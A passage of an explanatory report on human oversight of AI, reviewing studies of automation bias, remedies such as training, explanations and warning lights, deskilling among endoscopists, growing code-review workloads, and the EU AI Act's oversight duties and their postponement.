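Not all of the loss was harm in the sense used earlier, because the comparison group received good advice rather than no advice. Suppose a doctor would score 75 alone, 90 with good advice and 60 with bad advice. The gap between good and bad advice is 30 points, but bad advice lowers the score only 15 points below what the doctor would score alone. A third group without any recommendations would have separated these effects. The trial also had errors in half its cases, far more than a usable system would make, so its result is best read as evidence about *d*, not about how often doctors are misled in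 practice.

The trial may have measured the effect of wrong information in general. A mistaken note from a senior colleague might have misled the same doctors just as badly, in which case "automation bias" would be a misleading name for the effect. Testing this requires a control group that gets the same faulty recommendations, word for word, labeled as coming from a human colleague. Both groups should also get sound recommendations, because an AI label might make doctors more or less willing to accept advice of any quality. Any extra damage that faulty advice does under the AI label is the part due to automation. If there is no extra damage, the trial measured only the general effect of wrong information.

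### The same advice under a human label

A grading experiment in Greece had such a control. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers to review a student's exercise that had received 5 out of 10, with a checklist showing which of its five answers were correct. Some teachers saw a version with four correct answers, for which 5 was too harsh and the fair mark was 8, while the others saw one with a single correct answer, for which 5 was too lenient and the fair mark was 2. The researchers randomly attributed the original mark to a colleague or an AI grading system, then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

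When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark and 1.6 points away if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22 per cent. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

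This supports automation bias, though only for harsh marks, and it also supports much of the objection. About four-fifths of the gap under the AI label also appeared under the human label. Some of that may reflect the teachers' own views of what the exercise deserved, because no group graded it without first seeing a mark. The result for lenient marks is imprecise. Its interval runs from 0.63 points closer to the fair mark to 0.41 points further away, so on its own it cannot exclude an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks.

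Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the difference to teachers' belief in the AI's ability. That explanation is uncertain because teachers gave their opinions of its ability only after choosing a mark, and on average they rated human graders as more able than AI ones, even when the mark was harsh. People may instead find strictness more credible when it comes from a machine.

Two other experiments found that it made little or no difference whether advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered the physicians' accuracy regardless of its supposed source. In Kahn and colleagues' study of aircraft identification, participants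 changed their answers about equally often for an AI and for a human analyst.

So the objection probably holds for most of the effect. People give too much weight to a confident wrong answer whoever provides it, and labelling the answer as AI adds to the effect only in certain conditions. The wrong advice does patients and pupils the same damage either way, but a widely used system can mislead more people than a mistaken colleague can, because it can give the same advice in every hospital that has it. The objection matters more for choosing a remedy, since teaching people that machines make mistakes will have limited value if they would accept the same error from a person.

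### People who resist advice

Some evidence suggests the opposite. Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

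Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of cases, compared with 11.6 per cent for the public. They switched more often when the source was described as well tested (8.5 per cent) than when it was not (4.6 per cent), a distinction the public barely made. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias and that their trust is better calibrated.

The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds, before any advice, they identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is close to chance. People who are guessing have more reason to take advice than people who recognise the aircraft, so the cadets' lower switching rate could reflect skill more than a better attitude to AI. The groups also differed in sex and knowledge of AI, and the public survey dates from 2022. The headline of Defense One's *West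 Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) attributes the result to training, but the study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, and Kahn and colleagues say that they cannot prove the cause.

*Black Box Warfare*, a larger military study, tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants tended to reject the system's advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. This caution may be reasonable when an error kills civilians, but a high rejection rate does not by itself show that people rejected the right outputs. Rejecting good advice can also be lethal. The USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew, according to Kahn and colleagues, overrode a combat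 system that had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

Doctors in ordinary practice may also be less suggestible than doctors in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether specialists who worked with a chatbot called PreA had adopted its assessments. A statistical classifier could not reliably tell their clinical notes from those of specialists who worked without PreA, and the two groups did not differ significantly in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that doctors would catch an error. The researchers did not plant any errors, and a doctor who accepts a correct assessment will write much the same note as one who reaches it independently.

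Overreliance and underreliance can occur in the same people. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, fact-checkers made less effort when the AI was confident, but overall they gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior physicians who classified deposits in neck arteries made their most common error 88 times without AI and 21 times with it. The assistance clearly helped overall, but in 33 of 800 readings they had been right without the AI and were wrong with it. Making them more suspicious of every output might have prevented some of those 33 errors but lost many more corrections.

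### Training people to be critical

Training is the easiest remedy to put in a policy, but the evidence that general courses work is weak. All the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 20 hours of training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped, but it does show that doctors can still make serious errors after a course of that length. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a teaching page based on the Greek experiment, lists a study by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI-literacy course did not reduce overreliance.

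*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) found a similar pattern among medical students. After a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI, 185 second-year students worked on a diagnosis with a chatbot. The AI improved the answers of 65 students and worsened those of 26, and the students could not tell whether it had helped or hurt them. Because more students improved than got worse, telling them all to trust the chatbot less might have lowered the average result.

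Familiarity with technology is no safeguard either. In Greece, the AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or rated their own technical skills highly, although the differences between subgroups were uncertain. The cadets, who also knew more about AI than the public, seemed less suggestible. The two results need not conflict, since the researchers tested the cadets' knowledge with quiz questions, while the teachers rated their own skills, which may reflect confidence rather than knowledge.

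*The harsh verdict gets a pass* also lists a study by Beck and colleagues in which people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors. A course that spread this scepticism could still do harm. If a system is right 95 per cent of the time and training leads people to reject one more of every 100 right outputs, it must also help them catch at least 19 more of every 100 wrong ones, or they will make more mistakes overall. Training is therefore more likely to help if it teaches people to recognise the particular errors a system makes, with feedback on real cases. None of these studies tested that kind of training properly.

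### Explanations

Explanations are supposed to let people see whether an output rests on good reasons. A study in *Nature Medicine* tested this with nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, who used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, published by the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, plain-language explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 per cent when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students accepted wrong advice more often than experienced doctors.

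If both figures are percentage points from the same baseline, explanations help lay people on average whenever the AI is right more than about 62 per cent of the time, because 13*a* exceeds 21(1 − *a*) above that point. With an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, the average gain would be about 11 points. Explanations make people spoil fewer right outputs but also catch fewer wrong ones. An organisation that wants the best average result might well include them, but one that added a human reviewer specifically to catch errors should hesitate unless the reviewer knows enough to judge the explanations.

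Other studies also found that explanations make people more willing to accept an output. In *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), people who screened creative proposals, including experts, followed an AI's recommendations on subjective criteria 12 percentage points more often when they came with a written rationale. On objective criteria, however, screeners who engaged more deeply with a recommendation to fail a proposal overrode it more often, especially when they had a rationale to examine. An explanation is more useful when the reader can check it against something, such as a stated requirement, than when it is an argument about taste.

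The explanations in the Israeli study reduced aversion to the targeting system, but the abstract does not report whether the advice that people newly accepted was right, so it is unclear whether this was an improvement. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were most accurate when advice labelled as AI came with marks on the X-ray showing what it referred to. However, all the advice in that study was correct, and the marks might also have made wrong advice more persuasive.

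### Forming a view first

If people anchor on the answer they see, it seems sensible to have them commit to their own answer first. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing*. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, with 48 participants who classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors.

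The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. Participants then heard 40 recordings in four blocks of ten, while the AI's accuracy fell from 90 per cent in the first block to 60, 50 and finally zero. In the last block, the pictures of the sound waves did not match the sounds, a further sign of a fault. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half listened, gave their own answer, and could revise it after seeing the AI's.

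| Block | AI's accuracy | Participants' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 81% |
| Last, all participants | 0% | 58% |
| Last, AI's answer first | 0% | 65% |
| Last, own answer first | 0% | 52% |

Answering before seeing the AI's output did not help participants. In the last block every answer from the AI was wrong, so each participant's accuracy was the share of AI answers they rejected. Those who had answered first rejected 52 per cent, about the rate expected by chance. Their unaided first answers had not become significantly less accurate during the experiment, so they lost accuracy when they revised those answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. As the AI's accuracy fell, participants' confidence in their own first answers declined sooner than their trust in the system.

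The result does not show that judging first is harmful. By a rough calculation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 12.5-point difference in the last block runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. Over the whole experiment, the groups performed about equally well. An AI that is always wrong is also an unusual test, since doing the opposite of what it recommends would be more accurate than following it.

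The first block is more relevant to everyday use, and in it, human review made an accurate system's results worse. The AI alone was right 90 per cent of the time, but participants using it were right only 81 per cent of the time. They must therefore have changed at least 9.5 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, or about 21 per cent if they caught all its errors. In the later blocks, participants did better than the failing AI, so their review gave some protection against its errors, but they did worse than people working unaided. Only 12.5 per cent of participants reported unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5 per cent did.

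The skin study gives more support to judging first. Both lay people and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view, and seeing explanations first had an especially strong effect on physicians. But deferring less does not always make people more accurate, because those who hold on to their first opinion will keep some errors that an accurate AI would have corrected. The two studies also used different tasks, and a doctor may be more confident judging a visible mark on the skin than a faint murmur.

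On this evidence, an organisation should not rely on having people answer before they see the AI's advice as a way to catch the system's errors. Answering first takes more time, and people can still abandon a correct answer as soon as the AI disagrees. However, it records their initial answers, which shows how often the AI's advice improves or worsens them, and it may help people keep their skills.

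### Marking the outputs that need checking

The best result for a remedy in these experiments comes from a second trial by the same team in Pakistan. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to diagnose six cases with or without a "nudge". All the physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The nudge showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. It also gave each recommendation an accuracy score and a red, amber or green light, based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

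Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The earlier trial used a different model and different participants, so this result does not show that the nudge recovered about half of the 14-point loss found there. The confidence interval also includes a very small benefit. Physicians in the nudge group received both parts together, so the trial cannot show which one worked.

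A simple calculation suggests that the lights had more effect than the general accuracy figure. In an invented example, a system is right 95 per cent of the time, and a warning light comes on for 80 per cent of its wrong outputs and 10 per cent of its right ones. Of every 1,000 outputs, 135 carry a warning, and 40 of those are wrong. A reviewer who concentrates on the outputs with warnings faces an error rate of about 30 per cent instead of 5, which makes checking far more worthwhile and lowers the *d*/*r* needed to break even from 19 to about 2.4.

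This also means that the benefit may have come more from better information than from better thinking by the physicians. The lights were a second opinion from three other models, and a physician could have scored well just by following them. In the invented example, 10 wrong outputs in every 1,000 would carry no warning, and a reviewer who had learned to trust the lights would be less likely to catch those than one who had never had them. Models from different companies can also make the same mistake, particularly about a rare disease or a misleadingly written case. A trial that included wrong recommendations with a green light would show how much physicians still check for themselves.

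## How automation changes people's work

Most of the experiments on checking AI output lasted a few hours. People who work with a system for months may also spend their days differently, lose skills or receive far more work to approve. These changes weaken oversight, because a reviewer who can't do the task may not recognise a wrong output, however carefully they look.

### Bainbridge's argument

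*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of the problem, considers industrial plants where computers run the process and a human operator deals with abnormal conditions. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, mostly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around its target. After a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what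 the plant was doing, but someone responding to a sudden failure has no time for that. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not guarantee that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The plant's owners installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions seem broadly acceptable.

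The first operators of an automated plant still have skills from their years of manual work, but their successors will not. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

The argument applies only partly to AI that gives advice on one case at a time. Doctors who use the invented hospital's X-ray program never have to take control of an industrial plant in a crisis, but they can still lose the practice they need to overrule the program.

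### Four changes and how to detect them

Automation can change work in four ways, and each requires different evidence.

| Change | People affected | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| From doing to monitoring | Staff who used to do the task | How they spend their time, and how often they notice rare failures |
| Deskilling | People who could do the task unaided | Their unaided results before and after, compared with those of similar people who did not use the system |
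| Failure to acquire skill | Beginners | Unaided tests after random assignment to learn with or without the system |
| More work to review | People who approve output | Items per reviewer, time spent on each, and errors missed |

Results achieved with the system switched on cannot show deskilling or a failure to learn, since a good system can hide both.

### The Polish endoscopists

Colonoscopy provides an unusually direct measure of doctors' unaided skill. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera, and their *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

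*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to detect growths, as part of a trial with ethics approval. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers looked back at unaided examinations from the three months before and after the AI was introduced. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its introduction, to give doctors time to get used to it.

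The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 (28.4 per cent) before the AI was introduced and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. If the AI caused the fall, this was an interaction failure that harmed patients whose own examinations involved no AI.

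However, the study had no comparison group of centres without AI, and working conditions changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have spent less time inspecting the bowel, which the researchers had no data on. Detection also fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by results closer to the average.

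The results with the AI on also give reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, fewer than without it in the first. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the unaided comparison groups include doctors whom AI has already made worse. But in an earlier trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth. A similar gain would have brought the Polish rate to about 34 per cent if nothing else had changed. Either the doctors had become worse even with the AI's help, or the patients or working conditions had changed. Chance may also have contributed.

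Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. That could still harm patients, but a lapse of attention may be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of what happens when doctors stop using AI. The researchers followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

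| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The experienced doctors' odds of finding such a polyp were 0.93 times as high as before (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval, but the Norwegian data are still compatible with a fall of about five percentage points. The less experienced doctors had an average of 17 more months to improve between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

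Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may therefore disappear once people stop using the system. That would not help much if a hospital's AI suddenly broke down, because its doctors would go from regular use to none overnight.

Evidence from Japan weakens that explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from a centre that had AI in half of its endoscopy units from 2021 to 2023. AI use continued throughout, as it had in Poland, but unaided detection did not decline. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) adds that doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve without AI. However, three years of ordinary learning could have masked some deskilling, and all the data came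 from one centre.

A doctor's overall detection rate could fall without any loss in the ability to find the most dangerous growths, or stay the same while that ability declined. A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found larger adenomas more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. It suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Differences between the patients could also explain this, because the study did not assign them to AI at random. In the Polish study, the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

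Together, the studies do not establish that AI erodes endoscopists' skills. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing, which seems right. A better test would randomly assign doctors to periods with and without AI, and also follow a group that never used it.

Pathologists may face a similar risk. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, considers the diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Pathologists count plasma cells in bone marrow to diagnose it, and experts can disagree about borderline cells. If AI takes over routine classification, pathologists may see less of the full range of cells and become worse at recognising the AI's mistakes. This is plausible, but Gitau offers no measurements, and the colonoscopy results are a reason not to assume it will happen.

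### Whether beginners learn

Beginners have no earlier skill to lose, but they may learn less with AI than without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later quiz and did not finish the work significantly faster. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI improved people's immediate results but worsened their later performance without it, mainly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

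AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI during a study session gained about a quarter more on a later test than students without it. A smaller advantage remained after a week. But students who had studied with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, so some of their initial advantage may not have come from learning.

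These findings are compatible if AI harms learning when it replaces practice but helps when it explains something the learner then has to use. The evidence for this is weak because learners chose how to use the AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker solvers may have asked for help more often. Randomly assigning learners to receive either hints or complete solutions would separate the two explanations.

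People may practise differently if they expect to be tested without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programming. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those linked to teams for major contests that prohibit AI. Expecting to compete without AI may explain this exception, but these competitors are also unusually able.

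### More work to review

Automation can shift people's work from producing to checking, and this is clearest in software. Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before it is added to the shared code. AI makes these changes much faster to write, but someone still has to decide whether to accept them.

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied Microsoft's open-source projects after the first release of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in 2021. It compared contributors who used programming languages that Copilot officially supported with those who used other languages. The least active contributors submitted 17.7 per cent more pull requests. The most experienced reviewed 6.5 per cent more code, while their output of code changes fell by 19 per cent. These figures show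 experts moving from writing code to checking it, but they are historical, because Copilot was then far less capable than today's coding agents.

More recent evidence comes mainly from surveys. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Among those who answered questions about changes in their work, 71 per cent said they now focused more on matters such as design and intent, and 14 per cent disagreed. This could be an improvement, since human judgement is probably more useful there than in looking for typos. But 50 per cent said that reviewing code had become less useful for learning new approaches, and 28 per cent disagreed. Only 9 per cent of the people invited took part, and people's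 reports of changes in their work are weaker evidence than records of it.

The quality of submissions matters as well as their number. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7 per cent of the reviewers surveyed considered low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, and 25.9 per cent called them a major one. Xu and colleagues also mention cURL, an open-source project that in January 2026 stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws, after AI-generated reports had taken up its reviewers' time without producing useful findings.

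Automation can also reduce the amount of checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. AI reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent, and screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 without it. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), so the reduced workload probably did not lead to more missed cancers. However, screening started with two readers per mammogram, so it had more room to reduce checking than a software team with one reviewer per change.

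### How many reviewers a system needs

An organisation can calculate its review load before it introduces a system. If *n* items arrive each hour, a real check takes *m* minutes, and each reviewer can spend *h* minutes of every hour on checking, the number of reviewers needed is

*nm*/*h*.

At a hypothetical company, programmers submit 20 changes an hour. Checking a change properly takes 15 minutes, and each reviewer has 45 minutes an hour to do it. The company needs 20 × 15 ÷ 45 = 6.7 reviewers, so it employs 7. It then gives its programmers coding agents.

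| Situation | Changes to check per hour | Minutes per real check | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agents | 20 | 15 | 7 |
| Output doubles | 40 | 15 | 14 |
| Output doubles, and a tool shortens each check by a third | 40 | 10 | 9 |
| Output doubles, but people check only the riskier half | 20 | 15 | 7 |

If output doubles and the company keeps 7 reviewers, they will have just under 8 minutes for each change. They will still approve every change, just as the hospital's doctors signed films they had only skimmed. Even 14 reviewers would be enough only if changes arrived fairly evenly, because bursts create queues that pressure reviewers to hurry.

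The hardest number to find is *m*. A company could estimate it by giving reviewers changes with known faults and different amounts of time, then seeing when extra minutes stop helping them find more faults. *m* will vary between reviewers. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that workload and familiarity with the code both strongly affect review quality. If programmers increasingly leave the writing to agents, their colleagues may know less of the code they review, which would raise *m* while *n* is also rising.

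*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from the analytics company Faros AI that suggest review time has not kept pace with output. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more pull requests, and the average request was 154 per cent larger, so the amount of changed code was about five times as great (1.98 × 2.54). Review time rose by only 91 per cent. If that means working time per request, reviewers spent about a quarter less time on each line. If it includes time spent waiting for a reviewer, the drop could be larger. The teams chose how much AI to use, so other differences between them may have contributed.

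AI can also review code, but Newman and colleagues found that developers who used it for this did not report less difficulty keeping up. This does not prove that AI review is useless, because developers with the heaviest load may have been the most likely to try it. Still, a company should not assume that AI review shortens *m* without measuring it.

### Who does which part of the task

Extra reviewers help less if nobody knows exactly what they should check. Newman and colleagues found that some authors took too little responsibility for AI-written code before submitting it. An author may expect the reviewer to find any faults, while the reviewer assumes the author has already tested the change. Both can then follow the procedure without checking the code properly.

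In *Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows*, Khashu (2026) calls unclear human and AI roles a common source of failure in health care and recommends deciding which tasks are automated, which are augmented (done by a person with AI help) and which remain exclusively human. The paper is conceptual and has no data. The invented hospital illustrates why such a decision matters. Its ethics committee expected doctors to search every film for a collapsed lung, but the evening doctors came to see their job as confirming the program's result.

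Calling that task "augmented" would not have solved the problem, because both arrangements fit the label. A useful division of work would specify whether the person or the machine searches the film first, what the other must check and what happens when there isn't enough time. It should also account for the work left to the person, because removing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. Bainbridge criticised giving people and machines the tasks each does best, because this approach leaves out how to maintain the operator's skill and motivation.

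A clear rule may also give the extra work to the wrong people. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by less senior colleagues. This clearly assigns the decision to people with relevant knowledge, but they also have the least time to spare if the number of changes rises.

### Whether agents wear down their overseers

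Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They use the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" to summarise their argument that current designs damage the abilities people need to oversee the agents.

Their argument begins with the workload of overseeing an agent, which requires attention, knowledge of the task and an up-to-date understanding of what the agent is doing. Agents produce plans, actions and requests for approval faster than people can examine them, so users start to approve by habit. Over time, users get less practice at doing the work themselves. The developer may treat their approvals as a sign of success and use them to train the next version. This would favour confident, simplified plans that are easy to approve, which people would examine even less.

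Research on vigilance and automation bias supports the claim that attention declines. The evidence on lost skill is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies show, but stronger for beginners who ask AI for complete solutions. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a potential problem but do not show that it has made any particular system harder to oversee.

The slogan is also too broad. In Bainbridge's account, operators lose skill because they stop doing the work, so someone who supervises an agent on some days and does the same task unaided on others will not necessarily lose it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided practice and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. Bainbridge suggested a period of manual control in each shift or practice on a simulator, and The Straits Times reports that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally.

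They also propose grouping related actions for review, planting known errors to see whether reviewers notice them, and ensuring that reviewers do not benefit from approving the output. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data. They recommend that people record their own answer before seeing the AI's, although this did not help participants in the heart-sound experiment described earlier.

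### Skills that people can safely give up

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that users are expected to authorise. This counters the claim that people will learn to oversee agents well, but not the claim that some lost skills do not matter. Few programmers can write the machine instructions that run their software, because other programs reliably produce them. Few office workers can calculate a square root by hand, and making them practise would waste their time.

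Giving up a skill is reasonably safe if four conditions hold.

- **People can notice a failure without the skill.** Anyone can see that a calculator has stopped working, but a doctor who has become worse at finding polyps may not notice when the AI misses one.
- **There is a safe response that does not require the skill.** Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. If a failure develops within seconds, a person could not respond in time anyway, so the response must be automatic.
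- **Enough other people keep the skill.** Somebody must still be able to test the system, repair it and teach others.
- **No skill that people still need depends on it.** Programmers may not need to type routine code by hand, unless writing it is how they learn to recognise faulty code.

The third condition may fail even when each decision seems sensible. One hospital can safely stop training people in a skill if other hospitals continue, but they may all stop because each expects the others to continue.

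Availability matters too. Suppose doctors detect a condition in a share *u*₀ of examinations before AI arrives and a share *a* with its help, but only *u*₁ without it after they have lost skill. If the AI is available for a share *v* of examinations, average detection improves when

*va* + (1 − *v*)*u*₁ > *u*₀.

In an invented example, doctors find a condition in 28 per cent of examinations before AI is introduced. Afterwards, they find it in 34 per cent of examinations with AI and 22 per cent without it. The hospital finds more cases overall if the AI is available for more than half of examinations. In the Polish data, doctors using AI found fewer adenomas than they had before it was introduced, so if the patients and working conditions were comparable, detection would not have improved even if the AI had always been available.

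If its X-ray program broke down, the invented hospital could perhaps send films to another hospital. But its doctors still need to read films themselves, because the program gives no warning when it misses a collapsed lung. The hospital could have each doctor read some films without the program every week, then run the program as a second check so that those patients also benefit from it.

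## Human oversight duties and blame

Regulators often respond to the weaknesses of automation by requiring *human oversight*, which means that a person can monitor, correct or stop the system. The invented hospital's ethics committee did this when it required a doctor to sign every film. The European Union has put detailed oversight duties into law, though most do not apply yet.

### What the law requires, and when

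The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets oversight duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. It divides the duties between *providers*, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and *deployers*, which use it in their work.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

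The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

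The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed both sets of duties and weakened a third.

| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support the AI literacy of staff (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | Applies now, in a weaker form |
| Design the system for effective oversight (Article 14) | Providers | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
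| Appoint competent overseers and monitor use (Article 26) | Deployers | Postponed to the same dates |

Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Organisations now have to "take measures to support" the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The EU said it made the change because of the burden on smaller firms.

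Many older systems may never have to meet the postponed duties. A system already on the market when the duties start must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. The EU can also limit the design duties for regulated products where other EU law gives equal protection.

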